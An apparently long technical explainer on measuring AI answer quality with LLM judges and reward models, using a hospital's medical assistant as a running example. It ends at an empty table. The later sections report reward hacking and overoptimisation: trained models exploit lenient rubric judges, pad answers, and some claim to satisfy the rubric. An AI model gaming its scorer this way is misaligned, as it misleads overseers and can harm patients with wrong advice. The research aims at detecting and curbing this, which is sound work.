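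C already led on the raw rates, 82% to 81%, and a correction that uses the same error rates for every system could not have reversed that. Such a correction applies the same linear function to every raw rate, so it keeps the ranking and divides every gap by *J*, whether or not the gap is real. Here it widened a false lead of 1 point to 1.7 points. If the error rates truly are the same for every system, the raw rates are already in the right order, and the correction is needed only to estimate the size of the gaps.

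Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a case in which a judge reverses the whole ranking. The judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other systems by comparing their answers with its own. One system gets the same 80 right and 10 more. It matches the judge on those 80 and on the 10 they both get wrong, so it scores 90. A perfect system matches the judge only on the 80, so it scores 80. Real systems' correct answers don't overlap so neatly, but when Llama 3 70B judged the ten models that led a public leaderboard on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the ranking was badly out of order even though the judge's own accuracy was 79%. Dorner and colleagues also show that a team that knows only that a judge agrees with experts on a share *r* of each system's answers can be sure of the order of two systems only when they differ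 by more than 2(1 − *r*). For the hospital's 88%, that is 24 points.

How much error does borrowing introduce? Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives it for a single system:

error = [*θ* × Δ*Se* − (1 − *θ*) × Δ*Sp*] / *J*.

Here Δ*Se* and Δ*Sp* are the system's own rates minus the borrowed ones, and *J* is calculated from the borrowed rates. For C, the formula gives (0.20 × 0.20)/0.60, or 6.7 points. The same mismatch would cause a larger error with a weaker judge, because the denominator, *J*, would be smaller.

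Fiedler then simulated comparisons between two systems that were truly 5 points apart. When the judge's J differed between them by only 0.05, the 95% intervals from the shared correction missed the true difference too often, even for a moderately good judge. They missed it more often as the judge got worse. In a second set of simulations, J was 0.3 for one system and higher for the other. Once the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw rates.

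The same fault appeared with real models on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam. The true verdicts came from the exam's answer key rather than from human experts. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two prompted judges then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

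| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw acceptance rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's error rates treated most of that gap as wrong answers and put Gemma's accuracy at 24%, when it was 77%. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal.

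Using each model's own rates removed the confident error but left an interval more than 100 points wide, because J for Gemma was only 0.09. In law, the raw rates gave Gemma a lead of 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6, but only because they overstated each model's accuracy by about 39 points and the two errors happened to cancel.

Fiedler recommends that anyone who reports a corrected comparison also report J for each system and the difference in J, with intervals for both. In biology, the interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to −0.13, a clear sign that a shared correction was unsafe. In maths, the interval included zero, but the shared correction still turned a near tie into a confident lead for the wrong model. An interval that includes zero is therefore weak evidence that a shared correction is safe.

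The hospital would also have trouble detecting the problem with C. If its pharmacists labelled 200 of C's answers, about 40 would be bad, and the interval for the change in specificity would run from roughly −45 to +5 points, which includes zero even though the true change is −20. A prompted judge can show an obvious difference of this kind when it is built on the same model as one of the systems. Arena, the company that runs the voting site, reported in September 2026 that language-model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

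### Prediction-powered inference

If the hospital has to label some of C's answers anyway, it no longer needs to borrow error rates. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, uses the labels to measure how far the model's acceptance rate is from the experts' on the same system, and adds the difference:

estimate = (model's rate on the unlabelled answers) + (experts' rate − model's rate on the labelled answers).

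Suppose the pharmacists label a random 200 of assistant A's answers and accept 90% of them, while the model accepts 84% of the same answers. The model also scores 10,000 unlabelled answers and accepts 83%. PPI adds the 6-point difference and estimates that 89% of A's answers are acceptable. This calculation does not require separate estimates of the two kinds of error.

The same estimate can be written in another way, which makes it easier to compare with the alternatives:

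estimate = experts' rate + *λ* × (model's rate on the unlabelled answers − model's rate on the labelled ones).

The model accepted slightly more of the labelled answers than of the unlabelled ones, so the labelled sample was probably a little better than average, and the estimate should come down from 90%. The weight *λ* determines how far it comes down. PPI sets *λ* to 1. PPI++, a refinement, chooses the value that gives the smallest standard error. With plenty of unlabelled answers, that value is *θ*(1 − *θ*)*J*/[*p*(1 − *p*)], or 0.40 for the hospital. The Rogan–Gladen correction, applied to the same data, is equivalent to setting *λ* to 1/*J*.

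| Method | *λ* | Estimate | Standard error | Expert labels alone that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels only | 0 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 200 |
| PPI++ | 0.40 | 89.6% | 1.8 points | 264 |
| PPI | 1 | 89.0% | 2.4 points | 155 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 88.3% | 3.8 points | 64 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that part of this order holds in general. When the labels come from the system being measured, PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and for accept-or-reject verdicts PPI++ is as precise as any method can be. Plain PPI can still be worse than ignoring the model, as it is here.

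Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI needs a random sample of labels from the system it is measuring. Suppose the hospital used A's labels to estimate the quality of B, which is truly 60% acceptable and has a raw rate of 66%. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 60%. PPI adds the 6-point correction from A when it should subtract 6 points, and gives 72%. PPI++ stays close to A's labels and gives 83%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased when the calibration set and the new answers had different shares of good answers but the judge's error rates stayed fixed.

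Fiedler shows that when labels are borrowed from other systems, the PPI++ estimate is unbiased only if *λ* = 1/*J*, which makes it the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimate. A team that wants the precision of PPI++ therefore has to collect labels for each system.

On MMLU-Pro, PPI++ did better than the methods in the earlier table and used no more labels in total than the shared correction. With Mistral Large as the judge, it estimated Gemma's lead in maths at −0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9. In biology it identified the better system correctly but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. With a judge this poor, even the best available correction can give a misleading estimate of the size of a gap.

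### The factor-of-two limit

With PPI++, the hospital's 200 expert labels give as precise an estimate as 264 labels would alone. That is a disappointing gain from an unlimited supply of judge scores, but Dorner and colleagues prove that it could not be much larger. If a judge is no more accurate than the system it is judging, no unbiased method can save more than half of the expert labels.

Their argument depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Its square, *ρ*², is the share of the variation in the experts' verdicts that the judge's verdicts explain. Scoring more answers can remove the sampling noise only in that share, and the team has to measure the rest with expert labels. Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method has a smaller variance than PPI with the best *λ*, which multiplies the value of each label by at most

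1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ*² = *θ*(1 − *θ*)*J*²/[*p*(1 − *p*)].

For the hospital, *ρ*² is 0.24, and 200/(1 − 0.24) is about 264.

The second step shows that *ρ*² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the system is right. A rule that accepts every answer agrees with the experts on a share *θ* of them. Compared with that rule, a judge gains one agreement for each bad answer it rejects and loses one for each good answer it rejects. So if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the rule does, at least half of the answers it rejects must be good. For example, the hospital's model agrees with the pharmacists on 88% of answers when 90% are acceptable, and 18 of the 32 answers it rejected were good.

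Now write *h* for the share of good answers among those the judge accepts and *g* for the share among those it rejects. For two groups,

*ρ*² = (*h* − *θ*)(*θ* − *g*) / [*θ*(1 − *θ*)].

If rejected answers are worse than accepted ones, *ρ*² is largest when *h* is 1, its maximum, and *g* is one half, its minimum. So *ρ*² is at most 1 − 1/(2*θ*), which never exceeds one half. Each label used with the quality model is therefore worth at most 2*θ* labels used without it, or 1.8 if 90% of the system's answers are acceptable.

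High agreement doesn't protect against this. A judge that ignored the answers and rejected one in ten at random would agree with the pharmacists 82% of the time, and its raw acceptance rate of 90% would even be correct for assistant A. But its verdicts would have no correlation with the pharmacists', so they wouldn't reduce the number of labels the hospital needs. The hospital couldn't rely on the raw rate either, because it wouldn't know the rate was correct without checking it against the pharmacists' verdicts.

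The theorem assumes that the team picks the answers to label at random, requires an unbiased estimate and uses only the verdicts. It also compares the judge's agreement rate to the system's success rate, which is most natural when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. On a yes-or-no exam, these two numbers are the judge's accuracy and the system's accuracy. Judging medical advice may be easier than giving it, particularly if the judge can consult the drug guide. Dorner and colleagues allow for this in a more general version of the theorem, in which a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system can multiply the value of each label by up to four.

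A judge often falls far short of that ceiling. The hospital's model matches the pharmacists' judgements on 82% of assistant B's answers, which is above B's 60% success rate, so the limit of two doesn't apply. Even so, 200 labels of B's answers are worth only about 325 labels.

The experiments were similarly discouraging. On MMLU, where the judge's answers replaced the answer key, the possible gain stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. It was often far below two, even when the judge was better than the system it judged. On MT-Bench, where a prompted GPT-4 was the judge and human evaluators were the standard, the gain sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The gain then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model that was 5% less accurate, but not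 when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The systems and judges date from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions, however capable.

A team can get past the limit by accepting some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but restricts the error rates to ranges that the labelled answers make plausible, so that a small calibration set doesn't produce absurd ones. The mean squared error, which counts both bias and noise, fell by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Doing the same separately for answers on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were few. These reductions are useful, but the team still needs a similar number of labels.

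Assistants C and D are truly 5 points apart. To estimate that difference with a standard error of 2.5 points, the hospital's pharmacists would have to read about 460 answers from each assistant. PPI++ with separate labels for each assistant reduces that to about 355. Giving both assistants the same questions should reduce it further, because a hard question then lowers both scores.

### Arena's AutoEval

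Arena's leaderboards rank language models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous responses, and these votes arrive slowly. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) note that in October 2026 it was impossible to tell from the votes on Arena's maths leaderboard whether the top model ranked 1st or 29th.

Arena's AutoEval, launched on July 30, 2026, uses a reward model in place of users' votes on a new model until enough users have voted. Arena trained the reward model on millions of user votes. When a new model comes out, AutoEval has it answer real prompts from the site that other models have already answered. For each prompt, the reward model scores the new model's response and the other model's response, and the difference between the scores becomes a fractional vote, such as 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other.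 Arena combines these votes with users' votes on the older models and computes the ranking in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every model released after that. The rank correlation with the users' ranking was above 0.98, and most scores fell inside the confidence intervals of the users' scores. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the right winner over 90% of the time when the gap exceeded 10 points on Arena's scale, and every time when it exceeded 15. It was less dependable for smaller gaps, but users' votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other either.

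Rank correlation can be high even when close pairs are poorly separated, because most pairs in a long ranking are far apart. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 50 points, typical errors of 10 points would still leave a correlation of about 0.98. However, a 10-point difference in quality is small. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated system would win about 51.4% of comparisons, and ruling out a tie with a 95% interval would take about 4,600 direct votes.

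The reward model also predicted users' choices 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 did when prompted to judge. Arena's explanation is that many of its comparisons have no clearly better response, so the outcome depends on users' tastes, which a reward model can learn from their votes but a prompted judge has to guess.

AutoEval can rank new models with no fresh votes, even though Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge saves at most half of them, partly because a reward model can predict an average well without predicting single votes well. Suppose a reward model matches 70% of votes on evenly matched pairs. Then *ρ*² is only 0.16, and PPI++ could make 1,000 votes as informative as about 1,190 at most. But much of the remaining 30% may be disagreement among users, which averages out over thousands of comparisons. A consistent tendency to score a particular system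 too high or too low doesn't average out, but if that tendency is small, the ranking will be nearly right.

The theorem is about how many labels it takes to measure that tendency for each new system. AutoEval doesn't measure it until users have voted, and its scores before then rest on the assumption that the tendency is small. That assumption failed for assistant C. The evidence that it usually holds for Arena is AutoEval's record on the models released after April. That record is good, but it is an average over past releases, so the next model could still write in a style the reward model overrates. Arena also has to keep retraining the reward model as models and users' tastes change. Arena had already paid for millions of labels, and it can spread that cost over every later model. Dorner and colleagues list plentiful data for training a specialised judge as one way past their limit.

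Sargent and colleagues propose a more cautious method, PP-Rank. It keeps collecting votes on every system and, much like PPI++, uses a judge's predictions to get more precise estimates from those votes. Voting sites don't choose pairs evenly, and may show new models or close rivals more often. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits the votes imperfectly, a different choice of pairs can produce a different ranking even with unlimited votes. PP-Rank therefore weights each vote by the inverse of the chance that the site would show that pair, as the hospital did with its flagged answers, and gives the judge less weight on pairs where its predictions are poor. In simulations it reduced the cost of evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision. They also prove that, unless the judge is perfect, the site has to keep showing some pairs at random.

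Neither result shows that a reward model can rank medical assistants, because Arena's voters are ordinary users, not experts. They know which response they like, but often can't tell whether it is true. In July 2026 Arena added a separate measure of accuracy, using automated search agents to check more than two million claims from models' responses. Accuracy scores correlated only weakly with users' preference scores. A long answer full of factual claims can win a vote and still contain errors, which at the hospital could include a wrong dose.

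To build its own AutoEval, the hospital would need pharmacists' verdicts on many assistants. It can at least run a small version of Arena's test on past versions of its own assistant. For each version, it would compare the pharmacists' acceptance rate with the rate the model would have predicted using its error rates on earlier versions. With 200 labels per version, the pharmacists' rate is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the test would detect an error large enough to make an 80% assistant look like a 90% one, but it could easily miss the 6.7-point error that put C ahead of D.

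## What happens when the scored responses change

The error rates so far apply to answers like those the pharmacists labelled. If the hospital uses the score to choose between answers or to train its assistant, the answers will shift towards whatever the quality model overrates. They will also change over time, as the hospital updates the assistant and nurses ask about new drugs. Both are cases of *distribution shift*, a difference between the responses a model scores and those it learned from. The quality model's error rates can become much worse under distribution shift, even though the model stays the same.

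### Picking the best of many answers

The simplest way to use a score to improve answers is *best-of-n sampling*. The assistant writes *n* answers to the same question, the quality model scores each one, and the nurse sees only the highest-scoring answer.

Suppose one draft in a hundred is long, polished and wrong about the dose, and the quality model scores such drafts above all others. With one draft per question, a nurse sees such an answer 1% of the time. The test set of 200 answers contains about two of them, which are easy to overlook among the six bad answers the model wrongly accepted. If the nurse is instead shown the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, the answer is of this kind whenever at least one of the drafts is, which happens 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%, of the time. With 100 drafts it happens 63% of the time, although the model's scoring error is the same as before.

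Measuring this effect takes far more human labels than most teams can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised responses against a small model's score and used the gold model to measure whether the responses had really improved.

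They needed a measure of how hard they had optimised, and used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. This is the average of ln(*π*(*r*)/*π*₀(*r*)) over the optimised responses, where *π*(*r*) is the probability of response *r* after optimisation and *π*₀(*r*) its probability before. For best-of-n,

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With *d* for the square root of KL, the gold score followed the curve

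true quality = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

measured from the starting model's quality. Here *a* describes how fast quality rises at first and *b* how strongly the reward model's errors drag it down. The slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so quality peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. This is *overoptimisation*. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

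| Drafts per question | *d* | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen drafts already achieve 90% of the possible gain here, so a team that doesn't know where its peak lies loses little by keeping *n* small. The curve is well supported, because Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

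Random error in the score cannot explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fraction Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)) of any gain in score would be real. With equal variances, half of every gain would be real, and more optimisation would never lower true quality. A fall requires a worse kind of error, such as a type of response that the model greatly overrates, like the polished responses that give wrong doses.

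*Reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, gave a slightly different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*). It moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to a safe KL for the other. Larger reward models and more labels both raised the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. That threshold may not hold for today's stronger starting models, but it gives a hospital with 800 labels reason to be cautious.

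### What later work has confirmed and changed

Overoptimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for response length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

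Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best achievable gain is proportional to

√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of labelled comparisons and *K* is the limit on KL. Moving a distance *K* is roughly like picking the best of e^*K* responses, and *M* comparisons provide information about at most 2*M* responses. The best of *N* draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average, which is where the square root and the logarithm come from.

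The proof treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, but what a real reward model learns from one response affects how it scores similar ones, so the experiments matter more. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the team trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses per question. A straight line in √(ln *M*) explained 97–99% of the variation in those peaks. A line in ln *M* fit almost as well for the smallest reward model, but √(ln *M*) fit better for the larger ones.

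Either way, the returns from adding comparisons diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(ln *M*) by only 1.4. The theory also implies that ten times as many labels justify raising the KL limit by ln 10, or about 2.3, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many drafts. Aouad and colleagues did not test the rule on people's preferences or on a language model they had trained against the score.

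### Training against a rubric

Experiments from 2026 show the same rise and fall when responses are scored with a rubric, even though its explicit criteria might seem harder to exploit than a single learned score. The experiments used prompted judges, so the results concern written criteria, not scorers fitted to expert labels.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. During training, either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) scored its responses against rubrics. A panel of three leading models graded the same responses for comparison. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

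Before training, the weak judge wrongly gave credit on about 10% of the medical criteria. During training, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, and the judge's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Both judges made similar errors. They gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part requirement, when they inferred a claim it never made, or when it merely addressed the right topic.

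A stronger judge didn't fix every problem, because the rubrics left things out. In medicine, with the stronger judge, panel members preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when they saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and very little of it penalised errors or padding.

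*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the damage to adding up points. In the hospital's rubric for the warfarin question, an answer that never mentions bleeding can get half marks for recommending contact with the prescriber and a safer painkiller. With thirty criteria, a model in training can collect many easy points and miss the one that matters. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, and its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria that it had not trained on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. A language model did the grading, so the size of the fall might differ if physicians did it.

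Shortening the answers by 42% did not change the physician-criteria score, so length was not the main fault. Grouping the same criteria and giving points only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered a third of the loss. The full method rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

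The researchers could see the problem before they trained anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the rubric score changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The hospital can make the same edits to its own assistant's answers, and should not train on a score that barely changes when a warning is removed.

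### Why test accuracy doesn't settle usefulness

A quality model can do well on a test set and still be a poor guide for training. Two models might each wrongly accept 6 of 20 bad answers. If one model's errors follow no pattern, training has little to exploit. If the other model accepts every bad answer that opens with a confident summary, training will soon teach the assistant to open its answers that way.

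The direct test is to train a language model with each scorer and ask people to compare the results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did this with nine popular reward models. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the same language model on each resulting set of preferences. Users of Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models with each other and with a few models that hadn't had this training. The best trained model scored 1216 on Arena's scale, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original.

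RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results, partly because the team had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, and differences among top scorers are often noise. The best predictor was accuracy on individual preferences, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of question, which fits the idea that training exposes a reward model's weak spots. Accuracy at ranking whole systems had almost no predictive value. A scorer that is good enough for a leaderboard may therefore be a bad choice for training. The evidence comes from nine reward models, one language model and ordinary users, so it is weak evidence at best about pharmacists' judgements.

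*RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, includes a similar comparison. Nine reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the test, but the language models trained with them through reinforcement learning scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The researchers say the outcome also depends on how well the reward model matches the language model it trains, which a test score doesn't measure.

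Training with a less accurate judge can even produce a better model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used prompted judges to grade medical and science answers against rubrics, with either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, its ratings matched the reference labels less often than its verdicts did in all four settings, but the models trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons.

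Ratings probably worked better than true-or-false verdicts because they produce fewer ties. The training method samples eight answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight meet the same three of four criteria, true-or-false verdicts give them equal scores and the model learns nothing from that question. The gains were small, such as from 0.261 to 0.269 on HealthBench. Three language models supplied the reference labels, and another graded the final answers against rubrics, so the experiment could have missed the kind of damage that appeared on the physicians' criteria.

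If a quality model is accurate on the test set, the hospital has a reason to try it in training. The hospital then judges whether that worked by the pharmacists' verdicts on the trained assistant's answers.

### Slowing overoptimisation down

One remedy is to train several quality models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining them. Suppose three models score a polished answer with a wrong dose at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, and a plain correct answer at 0.70, 0.72 and 0.68.

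- The *mean* is 0.72 for the wrong answer and 0.70 for the correct one, so it picks the wrong answer.
- The *worst case* takes the lowest score, 0.30 against 0.68, and picks the correct answer.
- *Uncertainty weighting* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of 1, the scores are 0.63 and 0.70, and the correct answer wins again.

The last two methods help only if at least one model detects the fault. Three models trained on the same 800 answers may all have learned to give polished answers higher scores.

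Another remedy is to limit how far the assistant moves from its starting point. Many teams subtract a penalty from the score during training, and optimise

*s*(*r*) − *β* ln(*π*(*r*)/*π*₀(*r*)),

where a larger *β* keeps the model closer to its starting point. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. For a given KL, the gold score was the same with or without it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports something similar for rubrics, where a stronger penalty restored the physician-criteria score only once the model had stopped learning. A limit can prevent damage, but it doesn't improve the score being optimised, and the team still has to find out where to stop.

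Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find that point without a panel of judges. They put the rubric in the trained model's instructions and have it write responses. They calculate how much less probable those responses would be if the model couldn't see the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier. However, the panel applied the same rubric, so this check can't reveal faults the rubric doesn't cover.

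The remedy with the best evidence is to collect fresh labels on the optimised responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this, using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model in place of human labellers. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of responses from the latest version of a small language model. The researchers then retrained the reward model on those labels and optimised the language model again. After the first round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold model's score below zero. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even when the language model had moved far from its starting point. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

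Training on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. Restarting each round of optimisation from the original language model was safest, because a version that had already overoptimised often failed to recover even with a better reward model. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds helped little when they were small but more when they were larger. The study's models were all tiny by current standards, and its simulated labels were more consistent than real ones, so the number of useful rounds may be different at a hospital.

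If the hospital starts picking the best of 16 drafts, the pharmacists should label the selected drafts, because those are what the nurses will see. They could read 200 selected drafts mixed with 200 ordinary drafts written for the same questions. That would probably reveal a fall in the acceptance rate from 90% to 80%, but it could miss a fall to 86%. The team then keeps some of the labelled selected drafts for testing and adds the rest to the next training set.

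### How quickly a judge goes stale

New versions of an assistant write differently from old ones, even if nobody optimises against the score. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They sorted nine language models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of a set of difficult maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. The weak models were mostly older, though all nine came out between June 2024 and March 2025.

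The researchers paired a correct and an incorrect response from the same model to the same problem, and trained judges to pick the correct one. They trained judges from three language models, using three recipes. The first taught the judge to imitate explanations that led to the right verdict, the second taught it to prefer those explanations over ones that led to the wrong verdict, and the third combined the two. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct response when the pair was shown in either order. The labels came from the answer key, so the study measures whether judges can recognise correct reasoning, not whether they can follow expert opinion.

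Judges trained on the weak models' responses were less accurate on the strong models' responses in all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Outdated training may not explain the whole drop, because a stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. In a fairer comparison, which tested old and retrained judges on the same strong responses, retraining on strong responses improved accuracy in every combination, by 0.3 to 2.0 points with imitation alone and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with the other two recipes. One judge based on Llama lost 4.1 points on the strong responses and regained only 0.3 after retraining, so nearly all of its loss came from the responses being harder to judge.

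Retrained judges also remained usable on old responses, performing between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained for those responses. Old judges that were trained further on new responses were also tested on the strong responses. They matched judges trained from scratch for one of the three models, came within a point for another, and fell 3.3 points short for the third.

New questions were a bigger problem for the judge than new responses. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judge was less accurate on responses to questions it had never seen than on fresh responses to questions from the training set, typically by about 5 points and by as much as 10.2. This is direct evidence for splitting test sets by question. It also suggests that the hospital should add answers about a new drug to the training set soon after nurses start asking about it.

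Singh and colleagues found no training recipe or starting model that held up reliably, and they recommend checking each judge separately. The losses they report are modest, but they used balanced pairs. At the hospital, most answers are acceptable, so the model could begin to miss 10 of every 20 bad answers instead of 6 and lose only two points of accuracy on the test set.

### When the experts change their minds

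The correct verdict on an answer can change while the answer stays the same. Suppose new guidance lowers the maximum dose of a painkiller. An answer that the pharmacists accepted last year is now dangerous, but the quality model will keep accepting it because it was trained on their old verdicts.

Arena reports that what users consider a good response changes as they get used to better models. It trains its reward model on old and recent votes, using the old ones for breadth and the recent ones to follow the change. It also finds that as models improve, obvious failures become rarer and the reward model has to detect finer differences. Arena's evidence concerns ordinary users, whose tastes may drift faster than professional standards do, although new guidance can change a professional standard suddenly.

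The hospital can check whether the pharmacists' criteria have changed by having them reread 100 old answers without seeing the earlier labels. Some verdicts will differ even if the criteria have stayed the same, because people's judgements vary. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number, since carelessness should change verdicts in both directions. If eight verdicts change, all from accept to reject, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided less than 1% of the time.

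The advice to pool all labels also needs an exception when the standard changes. In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model's standard never changed, so old labels stayed correct. At the hospital, old labels on the affected drug are now wrong, so the pharmacists should redo those and keep the rest.

### A maintenance routine

For every answer it scores, the hospital should store the question, the full answer, any documents the model received, the date and the assistant's version. It should also store the quality model's version, raw score, calibrated probability, threshold and verdict. If it uses best-of-n, it should also store the rejected drafts and their scores. Each pharmacist's label should include the pharmacist's name, the date, the version of the guidelines and the answer's chance of being sampled.

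Some signs of trouble, such as a change in the acceptance rate, can be detected without labels. The hospital's model accepts 84% of answers. In a week with 1,000 answers, that rate should vary by about 1.2 points by chance, so a jump to 88% means that something has changed. The rate alone doesn't identify the cause. The same jump would occur if the assistant had improved from 90% to about 97% acceptable answers, or if the assistant were unchanged but the model's specificity had fallen from 0.70 to 0.30. About 1% of accepted answers would be bad in the first case and about 8% in the second. A random audit of 200 accepted answers would distinguish the two cases, since it would find about 2 bad answers in the first and about 16 in the second.

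*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check for assistants in training. Every 20 training steps, the researchers grade the same responses with the judge used for training and with a stronger judge from another model family. They track the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge credits. If the training judge were lenient by a fixed amount, the gap would stay constant. If its score rises while the stronger judge's score falls, the model is exploiting the training judge. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so the hospital should still ask pharmacists about some responses.

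Scores can also stop distinguishing between responses when too many are perfect. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses got full marks in 41.2% of groups. Some responses also claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, and a judge could reward those claims. One remedy the researchers tried was to make the judge quote supporting text for each criterion.

| What the hospital sees | Possible cause | What to do |
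|---|---|---|
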